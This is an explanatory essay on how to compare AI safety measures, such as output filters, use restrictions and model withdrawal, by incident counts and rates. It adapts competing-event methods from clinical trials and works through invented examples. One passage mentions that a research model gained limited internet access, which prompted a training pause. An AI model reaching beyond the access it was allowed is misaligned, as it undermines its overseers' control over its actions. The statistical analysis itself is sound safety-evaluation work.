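# Comparing AI safety interventions by incident rates when withdrawal changes exposure

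## Why withdrawing a model complicates the count of incidents

People often judge a safety measure for an AI system by whether there are fewer harmful incidents with it than without it. The measure might be a filter on a chatbot's outputs, a limit on what an agent may do unsupervised, or an order to take a product off the market. The number of incidents can fall because the system does less harm while people use it, because people use it less, or for both reasons.

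A model that nobody runs has no further incidents, so an intervention that only brings forward a model's withdrawal will lower the incident count and look protective, even though the model was just as dangerous while in use. Whether this is misleading depends on the purpose of the count. Earlier withdrawal does reduce the harm people suffer that year, but the lower count is no evidence that the model behaves better.

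Medical statisticians know this difficulty well because patients can die during a study. *Causal Inference with Recurrent and Competing Events* (Janvin, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined trial in nursing homes. The residents have a history of cardiovascular disease and take aspirin and blood pressure drugs. The investigators are concerned that over-treatment lowers residents' blood pressure too far and causes syncope (dizzy spells, which can end in a fall). They randomly assign residents to stop or continue both treatments. After 1,000 days, the group that stopped has had fewer episodes per person but more deaths.

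Residents were assigned to stop treatment at random and nobody left the study, so the lower count of dizzy spells is a real effect of stopping. But it is hard to call that effect protection, because residents who die can't have further dizzy spells, and the extra deaths in that group might account for the whole difference. Janvin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which everyone in one arm dies soon after the start. That arm has no recorded episodes, but an investigator can learn nothing from this about how the treatment affects dizziness.

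Their paper is about patients, and they do not compare a patient's death to the shutdown of an AI deployment. The counting works the same way in both cases, but the value judgments differ. Death is not an acceptable way to prevent dizziness, whereas operators often withdraw a model precisely to prevent incidents. An effect that occurs through withdrawal may therefore be what the operator wanted, so an analyst can't simply discard it as a distortion.

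### The basic terms

Here, an *incident* is a harmful event involving an AI system that can happen more than once in the same deployment. For example, a coding agent that deletes a customer's files in March can do it again in May. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and reports that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. If one developer logs near misses and another logs only harm, their counts differ even if neither has withdrawn a model.

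Wei and Heim also distinguish incidents from *issues*, which are conditions of the system that can lead to an incident once it interacts with an outside environment. Shutting the system down cuts it off from that environment but doesn't fix the issue, so the flaw will still be there if the operator later switches the same model back on.

A *deployment* is what an analyst follows over time, for example one hospital's installation of a model that writes up consultations. *Exposure* is the opportunity for an incident to occur, and analysts can measure it in time, uses, miles or conversations. For the hospital, it might be the number of consultations the model writes up each month. The choice of unit affects how exposure appears to change. If the hospital keeps the model running but sends it half as many consultations, exposure in months stays the same while exposure in consultations halves.

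*Withdrawal* means ending a system's exposure by taking it out of use, as when the hospital uninstalls the model. *Restriction* means limiting who may use a system or for what, which lowers exposure without ending it. For example, the hospital might let only its outpatient clinics use the model. A deployment's *withdrawal rule* is the policy for when to end it, such as "uninstall after the third incident".

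A *competing event* is an event after which no further incidents can occur in that deployment. In the nursing-home trial it is death, and for the hospital's model it is withdrawal. Janvin and colleagues write $Y_k$ for the number of episodes a person has had by the end of interval $k$. If the person dies in interval $k^\dagger$, then

$$Y_j = Y_{k^\dagger} \quad \text{for all } j \geq k^\dagger.$$

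The running count of incidents therefore stays fixed after a model is withdrawn, but it is still known. This differs from the related problem of outcomes that are undefined after death, such as a patient's quality of life. The number of new dizzy spells after death is defined and equals zero. Likewise, a model that the hospital uninstalled in March has zero incidents in August, and that zero can be added to the count, while the accuracy of its August notes is undefined because it wrote none.

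*Censoring* is the loss of information about the outcome of interest after some point in follow-up. Suppose the hospital keeps using the model but stops sending its incident logs to the developer in June. Incidents may well continue without the developer hearing of them. In a spreadsheet this can look just like a withdrawal, because in both cases the entries stop at some date. But the blanks are true zeros only after a withdrawal, since any number of incidents could have occurred after the logs stopped.

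A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened to a deployment under a measure that it may not have received. Say the hospital ran the model for a year without a filter and had four incidents. With the filter, it might have had two. Nobody can observe this counterfactual outcome, because the hospital ran the model without the filter that year. Janvin and colleagues write $Y_k^a$ for the count by interval $k$ had the treatment been $a$. They define a causal effect as a contrast between such outcomes *in the same individuals*.

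A comparison of two safety measures has to cover the same deployments under both. This rules out comparing the deployments still running in December under one measure with those still running in December under the other. If one measure leads operators to withdraw their worst deployments, the two groups contain different deployments, and part of the difference in their incident rates comes from which deployments remain.

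### Recall and withdrawal in European law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses *recall* and *withdrawal* differently from ordinary speech. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, a *recall* is any measure that aims at the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than privately. A *withdrawal* is any measure that aims to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market".

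Under the Act, a company that stops its distributors from selling a model has withdrawn it, even if every hospital that already has the model keeps using it. The number of new deployments falls, but exposure in existing ones doesn't change. This text uses "withdrawal" to mean the end of a deployment's exposure, which is closer to what the Act calls a recall.

Both legal definitions also depend on the aim of the measure, so a recall notice that half the deployers ignore is still a recall. Only the deployments that actually stopped affect the count of incidents, so an analyst who codes "recalled" from official notices will overstate how much exposure ended.

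The Act also defines a *serious incident* as an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. Most of what a developer would log as an incident falls well short of this definition, which also excludes all near misses. A marked-up version of *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments changed the definition of a safety component and added two categories of smaller company, but left the definitions of recall, withdrawal and serious incident unchanged.

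### From access limits to shutdown

Removing a model is the most extreme step a developer can take after an incident. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early catalogue of the options, focused on catastrophic risks and on models that the developer serves through an interface it controls. Its five categories sort the options by what the developer limits. They regarded most such limits as unenforceable for models whose weights anyone can download. The right-hand column below, added here, restates each category in terms of exposure and incident rate, the number of incidents per unit of exposure.

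| Category | Examples | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular users; keeping access only for an approved list | Lowers exposure; also lowers the rate if the blocked users caused more than their share of incidents |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, function calls, end users or applications | Lowers exposure |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters; shorter context windows; limits on fine-tuning or autonomy | Mostly lowers the rate |
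| Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications; narrower versions of the model; limits on tools | Lowers exposure, and the rate too if the lost uses were the riskier ones |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; powering off; decommissioning; a moratorium on redeployment | Ends exposure |

Few real responses will fit in one row, as O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine the options. In one of their fictional cases, a company finds that people are using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. It limits prompts per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services, tracks down the culprits, and lifts the limit some months later. Exposure falls for most customers, stays level for a few, and later recovers with a different set of users.

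The paper also allows for restrictions that trigger automatically when a system crosses a threshold, for instance where failures unfold too fast for people to react. An automatic shutdown trigger is a withdrawal rule in the sense above, and it makes exposure depend directly on whatever the developer monitors. If the developer monitors incidents, the deployments with the most incidents early on stop contributing to the count.

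Companies withdraw some models more readily than others for reasons that have little to do with how harmful the models are. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that many customers' applications depend on, since a shutdown can break those applications and send the customers to a competitor. Any incidents those customers bring would move with them, which is called displacement. Two models with the same fault could then have very different incident counts at the end of the year, only because one was easier to switch off.

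Three events in 2026 show the range of things "pause" can mean. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June, three days after their release, because a US order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

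Of the three, only the Fable 5 suspension took a product away from the general public. Exposure fell to zero for nearly three weeks before Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests). The requests the classifier blocks now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A count of Fable 5 incidents over June and July would therefore combine the effects of the interruption, the new classifier and the transfer of some requests to another model. GPT-6.1 Astra never went on general release, so its lack of public incidents is not evidence of how safe the model is.

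### An example with two measures

Real cases mix too many things at once to show the arithmetic, so an invented one will serve from here on. A developer follows a large number of deployments for 12 months. One fifth of them are high-risk, with 2 incidents a month on average, and four fifths are low-risk, with 0.1 a month. Over the year a high-risk deployment can expect 24 incidents and a low-risk one 1.2. With no safety measure, the expected count per deployment is

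$$0.2 \times 24 + 0.8 \times 1.2 = 4.8 + 0.96 = 5.76.$$

Five sixths of all the incidents come from the high-risk fifth.

The developer is weighing two interventions. The *filter* halves the incident rate in every deployment and withdraws none of them. The *pull rule* leaves incident rates unchanged but withdraws every high-risk deployment at the end of month 3, so each of those has an average of 6 incidents over the 3 months and none afterward.

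| Measure | From high-risk deployments | From low-risk deployments | Expected incidents per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 24 = 4.80 | 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 5.76 |
| Filter | 0.2 × 12 = 2.40 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2.88 |
| Pull rule | 0.2 × 6 = 1.20 | 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 2.16 |

This example assumes that incident rates stay constant, that the developer receives every log, and that users of a withdrawn deployment don't move to another system and have incidents there. It also assumes that the developer separates high-risk from low-risk deployments without error, which is close to what a simple rule could achieve. If incidents arrive independently at the stated rates, a developer who withdrew every deployment with three or more incidents by the end of month 3 would miss about 6% of the high-risk ones and wrongly withdraw about 0.4% of the low-risk ones.

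The pull rule leads to fewer incidents per year than the filter, 2.16 against 2.88, but it does not make any deployment safer to use. Low-risk customers are as likely to have an incident as they would be with no measure, and so are high-risk customers until their service is withdrawn. The filter, by contrast, makes every month of use safer for all customers. The pull rule has the better *total effect*, which includes what a measure does through withdrawal, but its *controlled direct effect*, which assumes that nobody withdraws anything, is zero.

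## Effects that leave withdrawal in place

The pull rule keeps every high-risk deployment out of service for nine months of the year. The simplest way to handle those months when comparing the rule with the filter is to count incidents over the whole year, counting zero for the idle months. Here $Y^a$ is the number of incidents a deployment would have by month 12 under measure $a$, and $E$ is the average over all deployments. The *total effect* of measure $a$ compared with measure $b$ is the difference between $E[Y^a]$ and $E[Y^b]$, or their ratio. Compared with no measure, the filter prevents 2.88 incidents per deployment over the year and the pull rule prevents 3.60.

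As in the nursing-home trial, some or all of a total effect can come from the competing event. Janvin and colleagues therefore also consider the effect on that event itself, which compares $E[D^a]$ with $E[D^b]$, where $D$ is 1 for someone who has died by a given date and 0 otherwise. For the developer, $D$ is 1 for a withdrawn deployment. The filter withdraws no deployments and the pull rule withdraws 20%. A developer who published only the comparison of 2.16 with 2.88 would conceal that a fifth of its customers had lost the service.

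Knowing both effects is not enough to tell how a measure works, as Janvin and colleagues also warn. Another measure might withdraw a random fifth of deployments at the end of month 3 and cut the incident rate by about 56% in every deployment. It would also produce 2.16 incidents per deployment with 20% withdrawn, but its customers would have a much safer product than customers under the pull rule.

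### Two rates in service

Dividing incidents by time in service stops idle months from looking like safe ones, but there are two ways to do the division. Let $S^a$ be the number of months a deployment would spend in service by month 12 under measure $a$. Then

$$\text{pooled rate in service} = \frac{E[Y^a]}{E[S^a]}, \qquad \text{average deployment rate} = E\!\left[\frac{Y^a}{S^a}\right].$$

The pooled rate is the total number of incidents across all deployments divided by their total months. The average deployment rate is the mean of the deployments' individual rates, with each deployment weighted equally. Medical statisticians call these the exposure-weighted and patient-weighted *while-alive* rates, respectively. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (2026) says the patient-weighted rate describes the experience of the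 average participant.

The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion of clinically interpretable treatment effect measures* (2020) illustrates the difference with four imaginary heart failure patients. Over three years, Ann and Dave have no heart failure events and Bill has one. Caren has three events in a year and a half, after which her follow-up ends. Together they have 4 events in 10.5 years, a pooled rate of 0.38 a year. Their individual rates are 0, 0, 0.33 and 2 a year, which average 0.58.

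The same split appears when the two formulas are applied to the running example.

| Measure | Incidents per deployment | Share withdrawn | Months in service | Pooled rate per month | Average deployment rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.76 | 0% | 12 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Filter | 2.88 | 0% | 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Pull rule | 2.16 | 20% | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.2 | 0.212 | 0.48 |

On the pooled rate the pull rule beats the filter. On the average deployment rate it is no better than doing nothing.

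The reason is that the pooled rate is also an average of the deployments' own rates, but it weights each one by its time in service. Under the pull rule the high-risk fifth supplies only 0.6 of the 10.2 months, so its rate of 2 a month gets a weight of 6% instead of 20%. A little algebra gives the general relation:

$$\frac{E[Y]}{E[S]} = E\!\left[\frac{Y}{S}\right] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y/S,\; S)}{E[S]}.$$

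When deployments with high rates tend to leave early, the covariance is negative and the pooled rate is lower than the average rate. For the pull rule, the last term is −0.268, which is the whole difference between the average rate of 0.48 and the pooled rate of 0.212. If every deployment stays in service equally long, the covariance is zero and the two rates are equal, as they are for the filter.

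A harmful treatment can look good on the pooled rate for the same reason. EMA reviewed simulations in which a heart drug cut each patient's rate of hospital admission to 0.7 of what it would have been. When the drug had no effect on cardiovascular deaths, the ratio of pooled rates was 0.722, because some simulated patients stopped taking the drug. When the drug also lowered the death rate by a fifth, the ratio worsened to 0.783, and when it raised the death rate by a quarter, the ratio improved to 0.688. The companies' statisticians explained that when a drug raises the death rate, the sickest patients die earlier and so contribute fewer admissions. The pull rule lowers the count in the same way by removing the riskiest deployments, although that removal is deliberate.

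The choice of rate can decide whether a real data set shows a statistically significant effect. *While Alive estimands for Recurrent Events*, a worked example for a statistics package, compares two arms of one trial over two units of time. The mean number of events is 1.57 in the control arm and 1.45 in the treated arm, and the pooled rates are 0.85 and 0.76. Neither difference is significant. The average rates are 1.07 and 0.76, and this difference is significant (p = 0.02). The control arm's average rate is well above its pooled rate, so by the formula above, control patients with high event rates must have tended to leave earlier. In the treated arm, the two rates are equal.

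### Where the average deployment rate misleads

EMA preferred the patient-weighted rate. It thought the pooled rate might help a hospital forecast admissions, but patients would learn more from the patient-weighted rate about what to expect while alive. It also expected the patient-weighted rate to give a consistent estimate of a drug's effect on recurrent events, whatever the drug did to survival. By the same reasoning, the average deployment rate would be the natural measure of how an AI system behaves in use. This works in the running example only because incident rates are constant there and the developer withdraws deployments on a fixed date.

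Suppose instead that the developer withdraws any deployment at its third incident, and that incidents arrive independently at the stated rates. A high-risk deployment then lasts a month and a half on average, so the pooled rate among high-risk deployments is still 2 a month. But the average of their individual rates is 3 a month, because some deployments happen to have three incidents in the first two weeks, which gives them very high rates. Across all deployments, this rule gives 1.53 incidents per deployment and a pooled rate of 0.16, both lower than with the filter. The average deployment rate is about 0.69, much higher than with no measure, even though no deployment has become more dangerous. If the developer withdraws each deployment at its first incident, the average deployment rate isn't finite, because an incident can come arbitrarily soon after launch.

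In medicine, too, early exits cause problems. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Patient-Weighted While-Alive Estimand* (Ragni, Martinussen and Scheike, 2026) notes that early deaths skew the distribution of individual rates, citing a 2023 overview by Schmidli and colleagues. The companies that asked EMA to accept the pooled rate gave this variability as a reason to avoid averaging individual rates, and added that no established method targeted that average. The variability did not persuade EMA, which saw it as evidence that patients differ in ways a regulator needs to understand. Ragni and colleagues have since supplied a method that lets the analyst transform each patient's rate before averaging. A transformation such as the cube root reduces the influence of extreme rates but makes the result harder to explain to a customer.

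A rate that changes over time is a problem for both measures. *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* (2026) argues that a test based on the pooled rate is fair only if the underlying event rate is constant. In its simulations, patients start at 2 events a year, and the rate rises by a factor of about 1.65 every 1.2 years. A patient who dies after 1.2 years therefore averages 2 events a year, while one who survives for 4.8 years averages 4.9. A drug that only prolonged life from 1.2 to 4.8 years would appear to more than double the event rate.

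With AI systems, the incident rate could well fall over time instead, if most faults surface soon after installation. Suppose the high-risk deployments have 4 incidents a month for three months and 1.33 a month after that, which still makes 24 a year. The pull rule now removes their later months, which have fewer incidents, and the average deployment rate rises from 0.48 to 0.88. An analyst who took this rise at face value would conclude that pulling the worst deployments had made the model nearly twice as dangerous.

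### Counting withdrawal as an event

A composite outcome adds withdrawal to the incident count with a chosen weight $w$, and the analyst compares $E[Y^a + wD^a]$ across measures. The filter scores 2.88 at any weight because it withdraws nothing. The pull rule scores $2.16 + 0.2w$. The two tie at $w = 3.6$, so the filter is better for anyone who considers withdrawing a deployment worse than 3.6 incidents.

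Medical statisticians have not agreed on how much weight to give a death. *Clinically interpretable treatment effect measures based on recurrent event endpoints* (Akacha, Binkowitz and colleagues, 2018), the request to which EMA was responding, mainly uses a version that counts a death as one more bad event, equal to one hospital admission. EMA saw no clear clinical meaning in this version. Akacha and colleagues also mention a harsher one, which gives anyone who dies within two years a score of 24, as if they had gone into hospital every month. If the developer gave each pulled deployment a score of 24 for the year, the pull rule would score 5.76, the same as no measure, because a high-risk deployment has 24 incidents when nobody pulls it.

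The weight is even more contentious for AI, since people can disagree about its sign. Death is a bad outcome in itself, whereas withdrawing a model does some harm if a hospital has to go back to typing its own notes, but may do none if the product wasn't helping its users. A developer that chooses $w$ can choose which intervention comes out ahead. Publishing the break-even value of 3.6 avoids this, because readers can apply their own view of what the service was worth.

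An analyst can also divide a composite by time in service. *While-alive regression analysis of composite survival endpoints* (2025) gives a general method, following a 2023 paper by the statistician Mao. The analyst chooses a weight for each type of recurrent event and another for the terminal event, adds up the expected weighted events, and divides by expected time alive. If a withdrawal has weight $w$, the pull rule scores $(2.16 + 0.2w)/10.2$ against the filter's 0.24, and the ranking flips at $w = 1.44$. This break-even weight is less than half what it was without the division, because dividing by time in service already counts the lost months against the pull rule.

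### The strategies of ICH E9(R1)

Drug regulators have a shared vocabulary for these choices. Under ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, researchers should decide in advance how they will treat *intercurrent events*. These are events after the start of treatment that either prevent researchers from observing the outcome or change what it means, such as a patient dying or switching drugs. Akacha and colleagues apply the five strategies in the guideline's 2017 text to patients' deaths. The table applies them to withdrawal.

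| Strategy | What it does with withdrawal | Quantity | Filter | Pull rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Counts incidents by month 12 regardless of withdrawal | Total effect | 2.88 | 2.16 |
| While on treatment | Considers only the period in service | Pooled rate; average deployment rate | 0.24; 0.24 | 0.212; 0.48 |
| Composite | Adds it to the outcome | Incidents plus $w$ per withdrawal | 2.88 | 2.16 + 0.2$w$ |
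| Hypothetical | Supposes that it never happens | Controlled direct effect | 2.88 | 5.76 |
| Principal stratum | Keeps only deployments that would stay in service under either measure | Incidents in that subgroup | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Sources disagree about the first row. Akacha and colleagues hold that a treatment policy strategy doesn't suit death, because the strategy ignores the intercurrent event, and an event that makes further events impossible can't be ignored. According to Janvin and colleagues, a later paper led by Schmidli, one of the 2018 authors, still gave the treatment policy label to the plain expected count. The objection has little force for incident counts, because the months after a withdrawal have true counts of zero.

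The last row compares the measures only on the low-risk deployments, because the pull rule withdraws all the others. A real developer would rarely know which deployments belong in that subgroup. Janvin and colleagues raise the same problem for patients who would survive under either treatment, and add that there may be no such patients.

### Restrictions and suspensions

Many AI withdrawals are temporary, whereas medical theory mostly assumes that the competing event is final. Claude Fable 5 was out of service for about 19 of the 53 days between its release and the end of July 2026. An analyst who divides its incidents over that period by 53 days instead of 34 will get a rate about a third too low.

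The definitions extend to such cases with one change. Let $m_j$ be a deployment's use in month $j$ as a share of its normal use, and let time in service be the sum

$$S = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_{12}.$$

Under a permanent withdrawal, the case Janvin and colleagues treat, $m_j$ drops to 0 and stays there. A suspension sets it to 0 temporarily, and a restriction holds it between 0 and 1. The incident count can start rising again after a suspension, so a suspension isn't a competing event. The total effect needs no adjustment, because it depends only on the number of incidents by month 12.

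Three variations on the pull rule start at the beginning of month 4 and apply only to the high-risk deployments. A suspension lasts three months, after which the same model returns. A cap halves use for the rest of the year. A ban also halves use for the rest of the year, but removes the riskier half, which we assume causes 1.8 of the 2 incidents a month.

| Variation | Incidents per deployment | Months of normal use | Pooled rate | Average deployment rate | Average rate per calendar month |
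|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month suspension | 4.56 | 11.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Cap on use | 3.96 | 11.1 | 0.357 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Ban on riskier uses | 2.52 | 11.1 | 0.227 | 0.288 | 0.21 |

When the analyst measures exposure by use, the suspension and the cap leave the average deployment rate at 0.48, as they should, because each use of the model is as dangerous as before. If the analyst counts calendar months instead, which may be all the developer has on record, the suspension and the cap appear to have made the model safer.

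The ban lowers the average deployment rate to 0.288 even with the right denominator, but it makes no particular use safer. Giving each deployment equal weight prevents a shift from high-risk to low-risk deployments from changing the result, but a shift between uses within one deployment can still change it. To detect a shift between uses, the developer would have to record incidents and exposure separately for each kind of use.

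A composite outcome with a single weight $w$ for withdrawal would count a three-week suspension as much as a permanent shutdown, so it is more sensible to weight each lost month of normal use. Compared with the filter, the pull rule loses 1.8 months of normal use per deployment and prevents 0.72 incidents, so the two score equally when a lost month counts as 0.4 incidents.

The closest medical parallel to a suspension is a patient who stops taking a drug but stays in the study. Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers keep counting that patient's outcomes. Akacha and colleagues warn that researchers may then be comparing the test drug followed by an approved drug with the control followed by an approved drug. If more patients switch from an ineffective test drug to one that works, the test drug can look effective. Something similar could happen if an analyst follows customers instead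 of models. Suppose a safety measure keeps suspending a new model, and each time the customer falls back on an older and safer one. The customer's incident count will drop, partly because of the older model. Akacha and colleagues recommend recording which treatments patients take after stopping, and a developer could likewise record which system its customers use during a suspension.

Sometimes people stop using the safeguard while the system stays on. In simulations that EMA reviewed, a drug cut the event rate to 0.65 times the control rate, and patients who stopped taking it returned to the control rate. Counting all patients for two years, whether or not they stopped the drug, gave a ratio of 0.685, or 0.700 if patients with many events were more likely to stop. The measured effect of a filter that customers can switch off should be diluted in the same way, most of all where the customers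 who see the most incidents are also the quickest to switch it off.

### Counts or rates

The main argument for the total effect is that it counts all the harm that happened. A person whose files an agent deleted in February is counted whether or not the deployment was withdrawn in April. Rates can hide the amount of harm. EMA gives the example of one group of patients who all live a year and have three heart failure events each, and another who all live two years and have six. Both groups have a rate of three a year, pooled or averaged. EMA observed that the second group costs the health system more, and that it would be hard to persuade a patient to take the first group's treatment. If the patients were AI deployments, the longer-running group would have caused twice as many incidents and delivered twice as much service, but both groups would still have the same rate.

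Supporters of rates, including Ragni and colleagues, reply that a simple count has the same flaw, since early deaths lower it too. For the same reason, knowing that a competitor's product had few incidents last year does little to help a company choose a model to install if customers had stopped using that product by March.

Ragni and colleagues also distinguish the two rates on causal grounds. The difference in average deployment rates between two measures is the average of how much each deployment's own rate would differ between them. The difference between two pooled rates can't be written as an average of this kind. It describes the whole population, which may be what a regulator wants, but it doesn't correspond to an effect on any deployment in it.

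Janvin and colleagues criticise both the rates and the composites. None of these measures can show how a treatment works, for the same reason that the total effect can't. Each combines the recurrent and competing events into one number, which weights them explicitly or implicitly. That number carries less information than two curves over time, one for the mean count of recurrent events and one for the share of patients who have died.

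The pooled rate illustrates the second criticism. The pull rule beats the filter on that rate exactly when it also beats it on a composite that adds 0.24 incidents for each lost month of service, because 0.24 is the filter's own rate. The two interventions would tie on the composite if it added 0.4 incidents per lost month. Choosing the pooled rate therefore amounts to valuing a month of service at 0.24 incidents, and an analyst who reports it has probably never considered whether that value is right.

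The companies' statisticians partly answered this in their replies to EMA. They said patients might ask how many events to expect over the next three years relative to how long they can expect to live, and that the pooled rate estimates this. They did not propose it as a way to study mechanism, and they agreed that the effect on death must be reported beside it. EMA declined to accept the pooled rate as the right target, but said it could envisage separate estimates for recurrent events and for deaths, with deaths assessed first. An AI developer following the same order would publish the share of deployments withdrawn and the months of service lost before making any claim about incident rates.

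That still leaves open which quantity to publish next. Janvin, Young and Stensrud (2023), in *We Need Subject Matter Expertise to Choose and Identify Causal Estimands*, fault the overview by Schmidli and colleagues for giving no detailed guidance on how to use subject matter knowledge to make this choice. In the running example, the right quantity depends on who will use it. A public body that wants fewer people harmed this year should look at the total effect and would choose the pull rule. A hospital about to install the model doesn't know whether it will be high-risk, and wants to know how many incidents to expect per month while the model runs. For the hospital, the average deployment rate of 0.48 is the right figure, and the filter is the better intervention.

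EMA pressed the companies for a measure that would recover the 0.7 built into the simulated drug, regardless of the drug's effect on survival. They answered that 0.7 was not the ratio of admissions among living patients. The simulation had also generated admissions for patients who were already dead, and a measure could recover 0.7 only by including them.

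## Effects that separate the safeguard from the withdrawal

In the nursing-home trial, stopping both drugs led to fewer dizzy spells and more deaths, so it was unclear whether stopping them had made anyone less dizzy. *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (Martinussen and Stensrud, 2020) describes the same problem with the effects reversed. In its imagined trial, 1,000 patients take a cancer drug and 1,000 do not. After five years, the drug group has had 250 deaths and 250 kidney failures, and the control group has had 500 deaths and 100 kidney failures. One scientist blames the drug, which leaves the body through the kidneys. Another thinks the drug kept more people alive long enough for their kidneys to fail. The drug group had 1.5 times as many survivors but 2.5 times as many kidney failures, which suggests that the first scientist is right. It isn't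 proof, because the patients whom the drug kept alive may have had the weakest kidneys to begin with.

Scientists must first define a drug's effect on kidneys apart from its effect on survival. They could ask what would happen if nobody died, split the drug into parts, or look only at patients who would survive with or without it. All three approaches can be applied to AI deployments, some more easily than others.

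### If nobody withdrew anything

The *controlled direct effect* compares two measures in a world without the competing event:

$$E[Y^{a=1,\,\bar d=0}] - E[Y^{a=0,\,\bar d=0}].$$

Here $a=1$ is the measure under study, $a=0$ is no measure, and $\bar d=0$ is a second intervention that prevents withdrawal in every month. The heart drug simulation set a ratio of this kind to 0.7.

In the running example, the pull rule only withdraws deployments, so its controlled direct effect is zero. The filter's controlled direct effect is 2.88 incidents averted. If the developer ships both as one safety package, the package's controlled direct effect is also 2.88 incidents averted, all due to the filter.

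Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) showed in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that whether a competing event, such as a withdrawal, counts as censoring depends on the effect an analyst wants to estimate. A withdrawal doesn't censor the data for the total effect, because the incident count afterward is known to be zero. The controlled direct effect instead requires the number of incidents the deployment would have had if the model had kept running, which nobody knows, so for that effect the withdrawal is censoring. An analyst who marks the months after a withdrawal as missing data has therefore switched to the controlled direct effect, perhaps without noticing.

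Medical statisticians mostly dislike this effect. Janvin and colleagues object that no feasible intervention prevents death from every cause, and that an effect is ambiguous until someone specifies the intervention that would produce it. *Separable effects for causal inference in the presence of competing events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2020) adds that no experiment could check such an estimate, even in principle. Martinussen and Stensrud call the effect scientifically uninteresting and note that it can't settle the dispute about the kidneys.

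The objection is much weaker when the competing event is a developer's decision, because the developer can simply leave the deployment running. "No withdrawal by the developer" is therefore a clear intervention. But a deployment can also end because the customer cancels or a regulator orders it, so an analyst still has to say which withdrawals the imagined world rules out. Without that detail, "no withdrawal" is nearly as vague as "no death". Preventing a customer from cancelling, for example, might take a long contract or a free service, and either could change how the customer uses the model.

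In the running example of 100 deployments, keeping the 20 high-risk ones in service from month 4 to month 12 would lead to 360 more incidents. A developer that already knows which deployments these are would have trouble defending that choice just to get a cleaner estimate. Software allows a compromise that medicine doesn't: the developer can keep running the withdrawn model on incoming requests without letting its outputs reach anyone. This would show what the model would have produced, but not what people would have done with it.

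If the developer will keep the pull rule regardless, the filter won't avert 2.88 incidents per deployment, because many of those incidents would fall in months after the deployment has been pulled.

### Splitting a package into parts

The treatment in the nursing-home trial was really two treatments, since residents either stopped or continued both the blood pressure drugs and the aspirin. Janvin and colleagues use this to define *separable effects*. They write $A_Y$ for the part that acts on the recurrent event, here the blood pressure drugs, and $A_D$ for the part that acts on the competing event, here the aspirin. The trial covers only two of the four combinations, both drugs or neither. The quantity of interest is

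$$E[Y^{a_Y,\,a_D}],$$

the expected number of dizzy spells if the investigators set each part separately, including the two combinations that no resident received.

Stensrud and colleagues had introduced these effects two years earlier, for events that can happen only once. They credit the idea of a four-arm experiment to the statistician James Robins, who presented it at a conference in London in April 2016.

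For the developer, the filter is $A_Y$ and the pull rule is $A_D$. With both in place, each high-risk deployment has one incident a month for three months and each low-risk deployment has 0.6 incidents over the year, so the expected count per deployment is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 1.08$.

| Expected incidents per deployment | No pull rule | Pull rule |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.76 | 2.16 |
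| Filter | 2.88 | 1.08 |

The filter's separable effect is the difference between the two rows, 2.88 incidents averted without the pull rule and 1.08 with it. The filter averts 1.80 fewer incidents under the pull rule because high-risk deployments are out of service for nine months, leaving no incidents there for it to prevent. The pull rule's separable effect is the difference between the two columns, 3.60 incidents averted without the filter and 1.80 with it.

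The total effect is always the sum of one separable effect of each kind. The package averts 4.68 incidents compared with no measure, of which the filter accounts for 2.88 and the pull rule for 1.80 if the developer adds the filter first, or 1.08 and 3.60 if the pull rule comes first. The filter's share of the improvement is therefore 62% or 23% depending on the order, and both answers are correct. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) makes the general point that there are two separable direct effects, one for each setting of the other part. The useful effect is the one whose setting matches the developer's plans.

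The filter halves the count in both columns because it halves the rate in every deployment and doesn't affect withdrawal dates. If it halved the rate only in high-risk deployments, it would cut the count by 42% without the pull rule (from 5.76 to 3.36) and by 28% with it (from 2.16 to 1.56). So a percentage reduction measured under one withdrawal policy may not hold under another.

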